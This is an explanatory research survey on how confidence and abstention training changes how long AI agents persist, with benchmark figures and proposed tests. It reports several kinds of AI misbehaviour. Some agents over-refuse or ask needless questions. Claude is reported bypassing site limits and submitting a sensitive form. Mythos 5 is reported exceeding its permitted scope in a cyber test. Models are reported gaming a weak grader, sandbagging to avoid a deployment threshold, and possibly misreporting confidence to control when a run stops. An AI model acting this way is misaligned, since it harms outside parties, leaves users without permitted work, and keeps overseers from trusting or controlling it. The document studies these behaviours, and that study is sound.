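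Doubt is a good reason to stop when no further attempt, check or new approach is worth the resources it would use, as was the case after ten failures in the example of repeated attempts. Past runs can also help set a step limit. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small coding model solved 18.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but none of its runs produced a correct answer after step 60, so stopping it there would have lost no successes. A stronger model might need a later limit.

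## Do caution and clarifying questions cost initiative?

An agent can act on its doubts without quitting the task by asking the user a question, declining one risky action, or noting its doubts and carrying on. These responses can still reduce its initiative if it asks about things it could have settled itself or declines work it should have done. In one set of experiments, prompting agents to report more kinds of doubt lowered their average success rate only slightly, but one model that asked many needless questions succeeded less than half as often. Stopping is correct when a rule forbids the only way forward.

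Most of this evidence comes from prompting models or comparing existing ones. The one study below that trained a model to abstain measured the model's answers but not how long it worked.

### Reporting doubt at every step

To test the split between confidence in an action and doubt about the request, Matsnev compared three prompts on five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2:

- **Confidence stated:** After each action, the agent gave its confidence in that action and explained it. The harness then left the report out of the agent's record of the run.
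- **Confidence remembered:** The agent gave the same report, but the harness kept it in the record.
- **Request doubt added:** Before choosing an action, the agent also rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1. At 0.5 or above, the prompt required it to ask for clarification.

The agents worked in WebShop, ALFWorld and REAL, a set of tasks on simulations of 11 real websites. Matsnev also made versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the requests, such as "put a mug somewhere", lacked a detail. An agent that asked about a vague request received the full request and continued, so a good question could help it succeed.

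The added rating made the agents better at choosing when to ask questions. Matsnev measured this with F1, which combines the share of vague requests an agent asked about with the share of its questions that concerned vague requests, and has a maximum of 1. On the ALFWorld tasks, average F1 was 0.39 with confidence stated, 0.50 with confidence remembered and 0.68 with request doubt added. On WebShop, the scores were 0.18, 0.21 and 0.46.

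Average success fell slightly with each addition. The table gives averages over the five models, and its last row also includes REAL.

| Tasks | Confidence stated | Confidence remembered | Request doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 20.4% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| ALFWorld | 60.6% | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| WebShop, half vague | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| ALFWorld, half vague | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |
| All tasks | 28.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

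Matsnev calls this decline "capability dilution". In runs that failed only after the request rating was added, the agent often reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and gave only a brief reason for its action. Matsnev concludes that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning at each step, and that reporting doubt uses some of the reasoning the task needs.

The results for GPT-5.1 fit this account. Its success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on REAL and from 31.9% to 26.1% on WebShop, but barely changed on ALFWorld, where the tasks are more structured. The other models do not show the same pattern. On REAL, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 1.9% to 13.0%, and GLM-4.7's from 0% to 13.0%. GPT-5.1's highest success rate on WebShop, 41.8%, came when it could see its earlier confidence reports. Competition for reasoning also does not obviously explain the drop between the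 first two prompts, since the agent wrote the same reports under both.

The overall decline of 1.6 percentage points may be due to chance. Matsnev ran each combination of model, prompt and benchmark on 100 tasks, for a total of about 2,500 runs per prompt. If the runs were independent, the difference between two prompts would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with agents that never reported confidence, so it cannot show how much the first report hinders an agent. Hathidara's household experiment has the same gap, because its control agent also wrote ratings. Training might reduce any hindrance by making reports take less reasoning. Matsnev cites SAGE-Agent, in which reinforcement learning raised a 3B model's accuracy at deciding when to ask for clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. Those figures do not measure how many tasks the model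 finished.

Matsnev's results also suggest that a rule for stopping runs when doubt builds up would mostly be a step limit if it measured doubt by multiplying the agent's confidence reports. On ALFWorld, this product predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, but random numbers in place of the reports did about as well, because failed runs were longer and had more numbers to multiply.

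### Useful and needless questions

The request rating changed agents' actions as well as their text, because a high rating required them to ask a question. Needless questions could explain some of the lost successes. The table shows results on the ALFWorld tasks where half the requests were vague. The share of clear requests that led to a question is calculated from Matsnev's published scores.

| Model | Prompt | Asked about vague requests | Asked about clear requests | Success |
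|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Confidence remembered | 25% | 5% | 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Request doubt added | 61% | 23% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Confidence remembered | 70% | 11% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Request doubt added | 93% | 66% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Request doubt added, threshold 0.75 | 98% | 24% | 34.8% |

GLM-4.7 asked clarifying questions about many more of the vague requests and completed more tasks. DeepSeek asked about two thirds of the clear requests, and its success fell by more than half. Raising the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 removed most of the needless questions and restored some of the lost success.

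DeepSeek's result is hard to explain by competition for reasoning alone, because adding the request rating lowered its success only where the agent could ask questions. On the original ALFWorld tasks, where it could not ask, its success rate was 70.9% with the rating and 70.8% without it.

Asking too few questions can also reduce success. When Matsnev raised GPT-5.1's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the model asked clarifying questions about 4% of vague requests instead of 48%, and its success rate fell from 45.7% to 31.0%. Each figure comes from at most 100 runs, so only large differences are informative.

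An agent should ask a question when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from interrupting the user. Suppose an agent is 80% sure which of two file formats the user wants, and an interruption is as bad as losing 2 units of work. If a wrong guess would waste 5 units, the expected loss from guessing is 1, so the agent should guess. If it would waste 100, the expected loss is 20, so the agent should ask. Questions are therefore more often justified at the start of a long task than in a short one, and counting them is a poor measure of initiative. An agent can also show initiative by working on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer while it waits.

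### Declining the right tasks

Refusing a task reduces initiative more than asking a question does, because it leaves the work undone. AgentAbstain measures this loss with pairs of tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The reasons to decline include missing details, conflicting instructions, broken tools and risks that appear only during the work.

The best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%, but its errors were split more evenly between the two kinds of task. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%.

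Which model is more useful depends on how often a task should be declined and how much harm a wrong action does. If 10 of every 100 tasks should be declined, then at these rates Opus would fail to carry out about 12.6 more good tasks than Gemini and would correctly decline about 1.4 more bad ones. Opus would be the better choice only if mishandling a bad task did more than nine times as much harm as missing a good one. That could easily be true of bank transfers, but probably not of drafting reports. The calculation counts every missed task as excess caution, although some may reflect a lack of skill.

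Across models and task categories, scores for acting when appropriate correlated weakly and negatively (−0.25) with scores for declining when appropriate. This may overstate how much caution reduces initiative, because some categories make acting easy and the reason to decline hard to notice. For instance, when instructions contained conflicting constraints, models were right about 90% of the time when they should act and 41% of the time when they should decline.

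Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at declining. Developers changed much else between versions, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of training a model to be cautious.

Agents often continued after seeing a reason to stop. On tasks where that reason appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to decline came after a tool had returned it. The search agents similarly kept using a tool they had judged useless. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A more cautious agent would have checked the new booking first, which would have taken an extra step.

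In 17.8% of the runs that called for declining, the agent avoided the harmful action but neither refused nor asked for clarification. Counting early stops would group these runs with clear refusals, even though the user learns only from the refusals that something needs attention.

### Training a model to abstain in a simulated home

Training can teach caution that depends on how a request is worded instead of what the agent finds. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied embodied question answering, in which an agent answers questions about a home from recorded images of it or by exploring it. The paper paired 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that the agent should decline, such as one about "the white cabinet" in a home with several.

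The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, to recognize these cases. Its abstention rate rose from 26.9% to 83.3% on unanswerable questions but, by the published scores, only from about 8% to 10% on answerable ones. The share of correct responses also rose, from 40.7% to 63.9%, so the model seems to have become more cautious with almost no downside.

However, the model had mostly learned from the wording of the questions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, the model still classified 85.9% of questions correctly, compared with 86.5% with the original images. A version trained without images also reached 86.5%, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 85.9%. Words such as "who" often marked the unanswerable questions. The fine-tuned model gave the same response to a question in different homes, even when it was answerable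 in only one.

An agent with this habit could decline a long task because it sounds impossible, before doing the work that would show whether it is. No one has tested this on long tasks, but the experiment shows that a good abstention score does not prove that a model bases its caution on evidence.

Prompting more obviously made models too cautious. When Wu and colleagues told the untrained model to abstain if it lacked information, its abstention rate rose from 28.6% to 75.9% on unanswerable questions, but also from about 9% to 58% on answerable ones. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explored homes abstained on nearly every question.

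Doubt can also make an agent work longer. In another test, exploring agents received clear and vague questions about the same objects. Among 100 runs that reached the object, the vague wording shortened the agent's path in 40, lengthened it in 44 and made no difference in 16. Some agents ended their search too soon, while others wandered through the home. The average path was only 7% longer, so someone comparing only averages could conclude that vagueness hardly affected persistence. This test varied the question, not the training, but studies of uncertainty training could miss an effect in the same way.

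### Stops that a rule requires

These costs matter most when an agent could have continued safely. Developers also want agents to stop when the only way to finish is forbidden, even if it would probably work. For example, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened to public consultation in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). The code is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), so it describes what Microsoft wants and is not evidence of how such training would affect persistence.

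Recent incidents show why a developer might want such a rule. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude getting data that required an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

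Over-persistence had more serious effects in a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

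Acknowledging a risk did not reliably make Mythos 5 stop. In an assessment of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack. In some of the original incidents, models tried to stop the task.

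Better estimates of success would not prevent such behavior. An agent can correctly estimate a 95% chance that a borrowed access token will work and still lack permission to use it. The agent should exclude forbidden actions when it weighs whether more work is worthwhile. It should look for a permitted way to finish, ask for permission, or stop and explain what blocked it.

A measure of persistence should therefore count stops required by a rule separately from stops caused by doubt about success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and in 20 of them a rule blocks the only way to finish. The table compares two training methods that both double the number of early stops.

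| Agent | Stops on the 20 blocked tasks | Stops on the 80 permitted tasks | All early stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| After method A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| After method B | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Method A taught the agent to follow the rule without changing its persistence on permitted work. Method B made the agent give up on 15 more permitted tasks without reducing its rule violations. The total number of early stops does not show this difference.

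Pairs of tasks like those in AgentAbstain could help distinguish an agent that stops because of a restriction from one that gives up. Researchers could run each long task once with the restriction and once without it, both before and after training. If the agent stopped more often on the unrestricted version after training, that would be a sign of lost persistence, provided that further work was still worthwhile. This test would be more reliable than asking the agent why it stopped, because the agent could cite a rule when it had given up.

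## How to keep the confidence report apart from the decision to continue

Training an agent to report its confidence can change how long it works in two ways. The training may alter the weights that determine the agent's actions, and the agent may react to reading its own reports. Developers still want doubt to influence when an agent stops, but through a rule that weighs it against the resources further work would use.

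Researchers have tried separate rewards, separate models and thresholds that apply only after training. Several of these methods improved confidence reports or decisions with little or no loss of accuracy, but none of the experiments measured how often agents abandoned long tasks.

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for reporting honestly on its work without changing the reward for the work itself. The model first does its task, and its answer receives a reward as usual. A system message then prompts the model for a second output, the confession, in which it lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy,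 and this score affects only the confession.

An abstention reward rewards a model for giving up, whereas under the confession reward an accurate report gets the same reward whether the model finished the work or abandoned it. A high score for the confession also doesn't reinforce the actions that came before it, which avoids the incentive to fail predictably that a combined reward for answers and reports can create.

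OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests meant to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to include cases in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. For example, if the model broke an instruction in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

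OpenAI also tested what happens when the grader is easy to fool. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the grader for both the text and the confession was a weak model that counted poorly. During training, the model learned to trick the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions became more honest over the same period, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

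Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing how hard the two tasks are. If an honest attempt at a hard programming problem passes the tests 10% of the time and cheating fools the grader 50% of the time, cheating earns more reward. Denying the cheating might also work half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, so admitting it is more likely to satisfy the confession's grader.

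Their follow-up experiment compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After misbehaving, the newly trained model more often reported that it had failed an objective, whereas the earlier version more often reported being unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test of deliberately poor performance. In most of these cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

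OpenAI trained a control model without confessions, but neither article reports task scores, steps or retries for the two models, so we can't tell whether confession training changed task performance. Rewarding the confession separately removes a direct incentive to work less, but the training could still affect the work because the same weights produce both the work and the confession.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) note in *Split Personality Training* that training a model to confess could in theory make it worse at its tasks if it uses the same weights for both. They instead train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to review the model's responses. The adapter is off while the model works, and the software removes the review from the conversation before the model continues, so training the adapter cannot change the work. When added to a model that other researchers had trained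 to exploit flaws in its reward and hide this, the adapter classified 96% of responses correctly. However, it reviewed responses for misbehavior and did not estimate the chance that a long task would succeed.

A confession also comes too late to help an agent decide whether to continue, because the model writes it after its final answer. A harness could request one partway through a run in a copy of the conversation, which would keep the request and reply out of the agent's own record. Researchers have used this technique to collect search agents' judgments of their results, but OpenAI's articles do not describe testing it with confessions.

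### Separate rewards within one response

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason, answer and then state a numerical confidence. In their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the reward for a correct answer applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for accurate confidence applies only to the tokens that state it.

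The DCPO researchers argue that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. They prove that, for an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on average for correct answers, the update that raises accuracy fastest partly opposes the one that improves calibration fastest. Separating the rewards improved both measures. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.128. When the researchers removed the separation and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. RLCR, which uses a combined reward, reached 56.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.139.

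Having to state a confidence can lower a model's accuracy if it wasn't trained to do so. The model trained only for correctness got 60.4% of problems right when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. Most of the gap between this model and RLCR therefore disappears when both have to state a confidence.

DCPO separates the tokens that each reward reinforces, but both rewards still change the same weights. DCPO could therefore change how much work the model does, as fine-tuning on the confidence statement alone did in Jang and colleagues' study.

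The form of the confidence reward also matters. DCPO penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target that combines the attempt's own result with the success rate of its group of eight attempts. The absolute gap is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can lower its expected penalty by misreporting its confidence. If the target were only the attempt's own result, a model with a 30% chance of success would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. Including the group's success rate weakens this incentive to report values closer to 0% or 100%, but the Brier score would remove it.

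### Giving the agent the odds and the costs

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) separates estimating the chance of success from deciding what to do. Another component supplies calibrated probabilities, the prompt states the penalty for each action, and the agent uses both to reason about its next step.

They illustrate the choice with a version of Pandora's box, a classic search problem. A prize worth 1 lies in one of three boxes, with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Each check multiplies the eventual payoff by d, so checking reduces the payoff more when d is low.

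The agent can find the best choice by working backward from the end of the game. Let q be the chance that the likeliest remaining box holds the prize, and V′ the value of the game if that box turns out to be empty. The value of the game is then

V = max{q, d[q + (1 − q)V′]}.

The first term is the value of guessing now. The second is the value of checking the most likely box. The agent finds the prize there with probability q and otherwise faces the same game with one fewer box. When only one box remains, V is 1, because the agent knows where the prize is. If the first box is empty, the chances for the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

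| Situation | Choice | Value when d = 0.8 | Value when d = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes left | Guess | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two boxes left | Check | 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.80 | 0.55 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.55 |
| Three boxes left | Guess | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three boxes left | Check | 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.72 | 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.44 |

When d is 0.8, the agent should check, and when d is 0.55, it should guess. The best choice changes when d is about 0.62. The agent is equally unsure in both games, so the best choice differs even though its honest confidence report is the same. A developer who trained the agent to check whenever it was only 50% sure would therefore have to retrain it if the penalty for checking increased.

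Ding and colleagues give a simpler rule in their main text, which is to guess if the likeliest box's chance exceeds d and otherwise check. This rule fails when d is 0.55. The likeliest box's chance is 0.5, so the agent would check and expect 0.44, when it could expect 0.50 by guessing. Their full procedure uses the recursion and avoids this error.

Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 100 random games with three boxes. When the model was given the chances and could reason before acting, it followed the best policy in 94% of games. With reasoning turned off, it did so in only 20%, so providing the chances was not enough. Without the chances, it followed the best policy in 23% of games, but it could not determine which box was likeliest.

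### What the estimates changed

Ding and colleagues then tried the method on factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The model could answer from memory or first retrieve a document, but retrieval multiplied the reward for a correct answer by between 0.1 and 0.65. They asked the model how confident it was that it could answer correctly from memory, then corrected this number using its past success rates, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029.

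With the corrected estimate in its prompt, the agent earned an average reward of 0.293, compared with 0.283 without it. It retrieved documents for 65.3% of questions instead of 61.4%, so better information about its own ability led it to do slightly more work. It also adjusted more to the penalty for retrieval, retrieving more often when the penalty was low and less often when it was high. The difference in reward is small for a test of 1,000 questions and could be due to chance. The experiment included no agent trained by reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether giving an agent these estimates works better than ordinary training.

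The file-reading experiment did make that comparison. An agent had to write code to load a data file and answer a question about it without knowing the file's format. It could test one feature of the format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns, or run its code and see whether it worked. Each action reduced the reward, and the ratio between the two reductions varied. File names gave clues about the format, and a small predictor turned them into probabilities for each feature.

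| Agent | Format tests per task | Code runs per task | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with estimates | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning, with estimates | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The estimates raised the trained agent's reward by 3.5%. The gain was statistically significant in the two settings where running code was penalized least, and there was almost no difference in the other two. The agent trained without estimates always tested the format before running any code, whatever the penalties, while the agent with estimates sometimes ran its code first when the penalty for doing so was low.

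The agent's total work barely changed, from 3.52 tests and code runs per task to 3.44. A developer would want this from a good estimate, because the agent redistributed its effort rather than just reducing it. But the tasks took three or four turns and every run ended with an answer, so the experiment does not show whether an agent with a low estimate would abandon a task that takes hours.

Calibrate-Then-Act does worse than ordinary reinforcement learning when its estimates are bad. Its small predictor identified 67% of format features correctly. When Ding and colleagues replaced the predictor's output with equal probabilities, the average reward fell to 0.251, compared with 0.259 for ordinary reinforcement learning without estimates. Confidently wrong estimates lowered the reward to 0.203 and raised the number of code runs per task from 1.46 to 2.26, because the agent had to recover from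 more failed attempts.

### Separate models for beliefs and actions

A model working on a long task is unsure about many things besides whether it will succeed, such as where an object is or whether a door is locked. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to track this uncertainty.

After each step, the belief model updates a list of short claims about the environment and attaches one of seven labels to each, from "confirmed" to "unknown". Its prompt prohibits plans, intentions and recommendations. The action model then chooses what to do next using the goal, this list and the latest observation, but not the full history. The researchers trained both models together on text-adventure games with a limit of 15 steps, then tested them on harder games with a limit of 100.

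The table averages results over three kinds of game. The ordinary agent also trained by reinforcement learning but chose its actions directly from the history. The two-label version could mark a claim only as confirmed or unknown.

| Agent | Success, Qwen2.5-3B | Steps, Qwen2.5-3B | Success, Qwen3-4B | Steps, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 58.3% | 38.2 | 74.0% | 29.8 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 43.3 | 79.3% | 35.0 |
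| Agent-BRACE with two labels | 68.3% | 49.5 | 65.3% | 50.1 |

Agents that wrote down their doubts in detail took about five more steps per game than ordinary agents and succeeded more often. Most of the extra steps came from the cooking games, where Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 75.5% to 69.0%. The ordinary agent's history also outgrew the model's context limit, which may have shortened some of its runs. The comparison with the two-label version is more informative because that version also used a compact list. Compared with it, finer labels raised success and reduced the number of steps.

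We can learn little about quitting from these results, because a game ended only when the agent reached the goal or ran out of steps. The labels also described the environment, not the chance of winning.

The belief model's calibration was poor by the paper's own measure. The Brier score of its claims improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. Singh and colleagues describe this as better than chance, but a model that put 50% on every claim would have done better, scoring 0.25. Part of the problem is how the labels were converted into numbers. "Unknown" counted as a probability of about zero, although the prompt defined it as having no evidence, and 54% to 68% of the claims with this label were true. The confident labels were much more reliable, and at least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true.

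The two jobs also overlap in training. The belief model's reward averaged four scores, one of which was whether the agent won the game. If calling a locked door "unlikely" to matter led the action model to explore more usefully, the belief model could earn reward for that label whether or not it was accurate. When the researchers rewarded beliefs only for winning, the 3B agent's success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points and the 4B agent's by 18.5, so the smaller agent won almost as often without a separate reward for accuracy. A developer who wants honest reports should leave task success out of the belief model's reward, even if the agent then wins less often.

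### Setting the threshold after training

Developers could also set the confidence level below which the model stops, rather than training it into the model. They could then set it high for bank transfers and low for draft reports.

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt does not reliably keep the confidence report apart from the decision to continue. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen.

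Poor self-knowledge was only one cause. Moon also showed the models a possible answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The gap between this result and Qwen3-8B's 94% on the box games may be due to reasoning. Moon measured an immediate choice between two options, and Qwen3-8B also did badly when it could not reason first. An agent may need both a probability and a chance to reason about what to do with it.

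Training on many thresholds has not made models follow them reliably. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in which each prompt stated a randomly chosen threshold and the penalty for errors matched it. The model's refusal rate still did not change with the threshold. Moon's trained models also failed to follow new thresholds consistently.

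*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that trains the confidence score and leaves the decision for later. For each of several tolerated error rates, the method finds the confidence threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping errors within that rate. The reward then depends on whether the model's confidence puts each answer on the correct side of the threshold. Because training covers several error rates, the developer can choose one without retraining the model.

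Ordinary software can apply such a threshold exactly. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate adapter to judge its answers. Software showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, the system with the adapter showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter that used the original model's own corrected confidence showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The adapter therefore provided about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions with almost the same number of errors. Training Qwen3-14B itself to abstain did not produce consistent gains.

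An outside threshold fails when the confidence estimates it relies on do not carry over to new tasks. Davidov and colleagues set a quitting threshold on half of their test problems, and the quitting rate on the other half, from the same dataset, came within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. When Terven and colleagues moved their system from TriviaQA to questions from NQ-Open, it scored worse than a system that never answered. Moon's outside threshold also lost its advantage when calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA. A threshold set on short coding tasks could similarly be wrong for long ones.

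### When software decides whether to continue

On a long task, the harness can apply the threshold. It can prompt for the agent's chance of success in a copy of the conversation, then use that estimate and the resources further work would take to decide whether to continue the run, request a check or end it. The agent never sees the report, and the developer can change the rule without retraining. The search experiments showed that an enforced rule can raise the success rate but can also end runs that were about to recover.

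If such a rule is active during training, the agent can learn to misreport its confidence to control when runs end. Suppose that the harness ends any run with a reported chance of success below 20%, and that the agent's true chance is 15%. Success earns 1 point, further steps carry no penalty, and the reward subtracts the Brier score. Reporting 20% instead of 15% lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.0025 points, but being allowed to continue raises it by 0.15 points, 60 times as much. With a large enough penalty for each step, the agent would instead gain by underreporting its confidence so that the harness ends the run. Developers can avoid both incentives by collecting reports during training without letting them affect the run, and turning on the stopping rule only after training.

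The methods differ in which route from report to work they leave open.

| Method | Does training the report change the weights that do the work? | Does the agent use the report while working? | What decides whether to continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions | Yes | No, it comes after the answer | The agent |
| DCPO | Yes | No, it comes after the answer | The agent |
| Separate review adapter | No | No | The agent |
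| Calibrate-Then-Act | No | Yes | The agent, after comparing costs |
| Agent-BRACE | No, but the models train together | Yes | The action model |
| Separate adapter with a threshold | No | No | Software |

A separate adapter with an outside stopping rule best protects against a change in effort, but a fixed rule uses less information about the task than the agent has. For example, the agent may have just thought of a new approach, which is a reason to continue that a single probability does not capture. Calibrate-Then-Act lets the agent use such information, but depends on it to reason well about the resources each step uses. A harness could combine the two methods by showing the agent the probability estimate and the resources another step would take, and overriding the agent only when its choice would waste a lot of them.

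### Testing a model before and after training

Developers can find out whether uncertainty training has changed an agent's effort by comparing three models: the starting model, the model with uncertainty training, and a control that received the same amount of training on the same tasks without the reward for expressing uncertainty. Without the control, they could mistake an effect of ordinary training for an effect of that reward.

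The models should attempt three kinds of long task:

- Solvable tasks, which some agent or person has completed within the budget.
- Unsolvable tasks, where something essential is missing and the agent can discover this by working.
- Recoverable tasks, where the harness causes a problem that the agent can overcome, such as a tool that fails three times and then works.

Every task should let the agent quit, since otherwise researchers cannot observe quitting. For each run, the harness should record the steps, the working time, the unused budget and what the agent did after each error. It should also record whether the run ended with a claim of completion, a question, a statement that the task is impossible, a silent stop or an exhausted budget. The agent's own explanation should go in a separate column because it may be inaccurate. The harness should ask for confidence at fixed points in copies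 of the conversation, so that the question does not affect the original run. If the deployed agent will write confidence reports in its own record, some runs should include them and others should not.

The table gives invented results for a control and three possible outcomes of uncertainty training.

| Model | Solvable tasks abandoned | Errors retried on recoverable tasks | Median steps before stopping on unsolvable tasks |
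|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10% | 80% | 200 |
| Only the reports changed | 10% | 80% | 200 |
| The agent stops more wisely | 10% | 80% | 90 |
| The reports leaked into effort | 25% | 50% | 90 |

A test with only unsolvable tasks could not distinguish the last two models. A leak would make the trained agent give up more often, or retry less, on tasks where further work would have helped. Taking fewer steps on completed tasks is not evidence of a leak, since the agent may have become more efficient. A leak could also have the opposite effect, making the agent check finished work repeatedly or work much longer on unsolvable tasks.

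To check whether an agent stopped too soon, the harness can save the run's state when the agent quits and make a copy continue for a fixed additional budget. If 50% of the trained model's abandoned runs succeed when continued, compared with 20% of the control's, the trained model has become worse at choosing when to stop. This would be stronger evidence than Zheng and colleagues had, because they could only compare stopped runs with similar runs that happened to continue.

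A further experiment can show how the confidence training is affecting the decision to continue. In some runs, the harness would change a confidence report of 30% in the agent's record to 70% and leave everything else the same. If the agent then works longer, it is reacting to the number, and keeping reports out of its record should help. If it gives up early even when its record contains no reports, the training has changed the weights that determine its actions, and the developer needs a different reward or a separate adapter.

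Such a test would need about 200 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in abandoned tasks from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so a test that includes them would need more runs. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because a difference between two single training runs could be due to chance.
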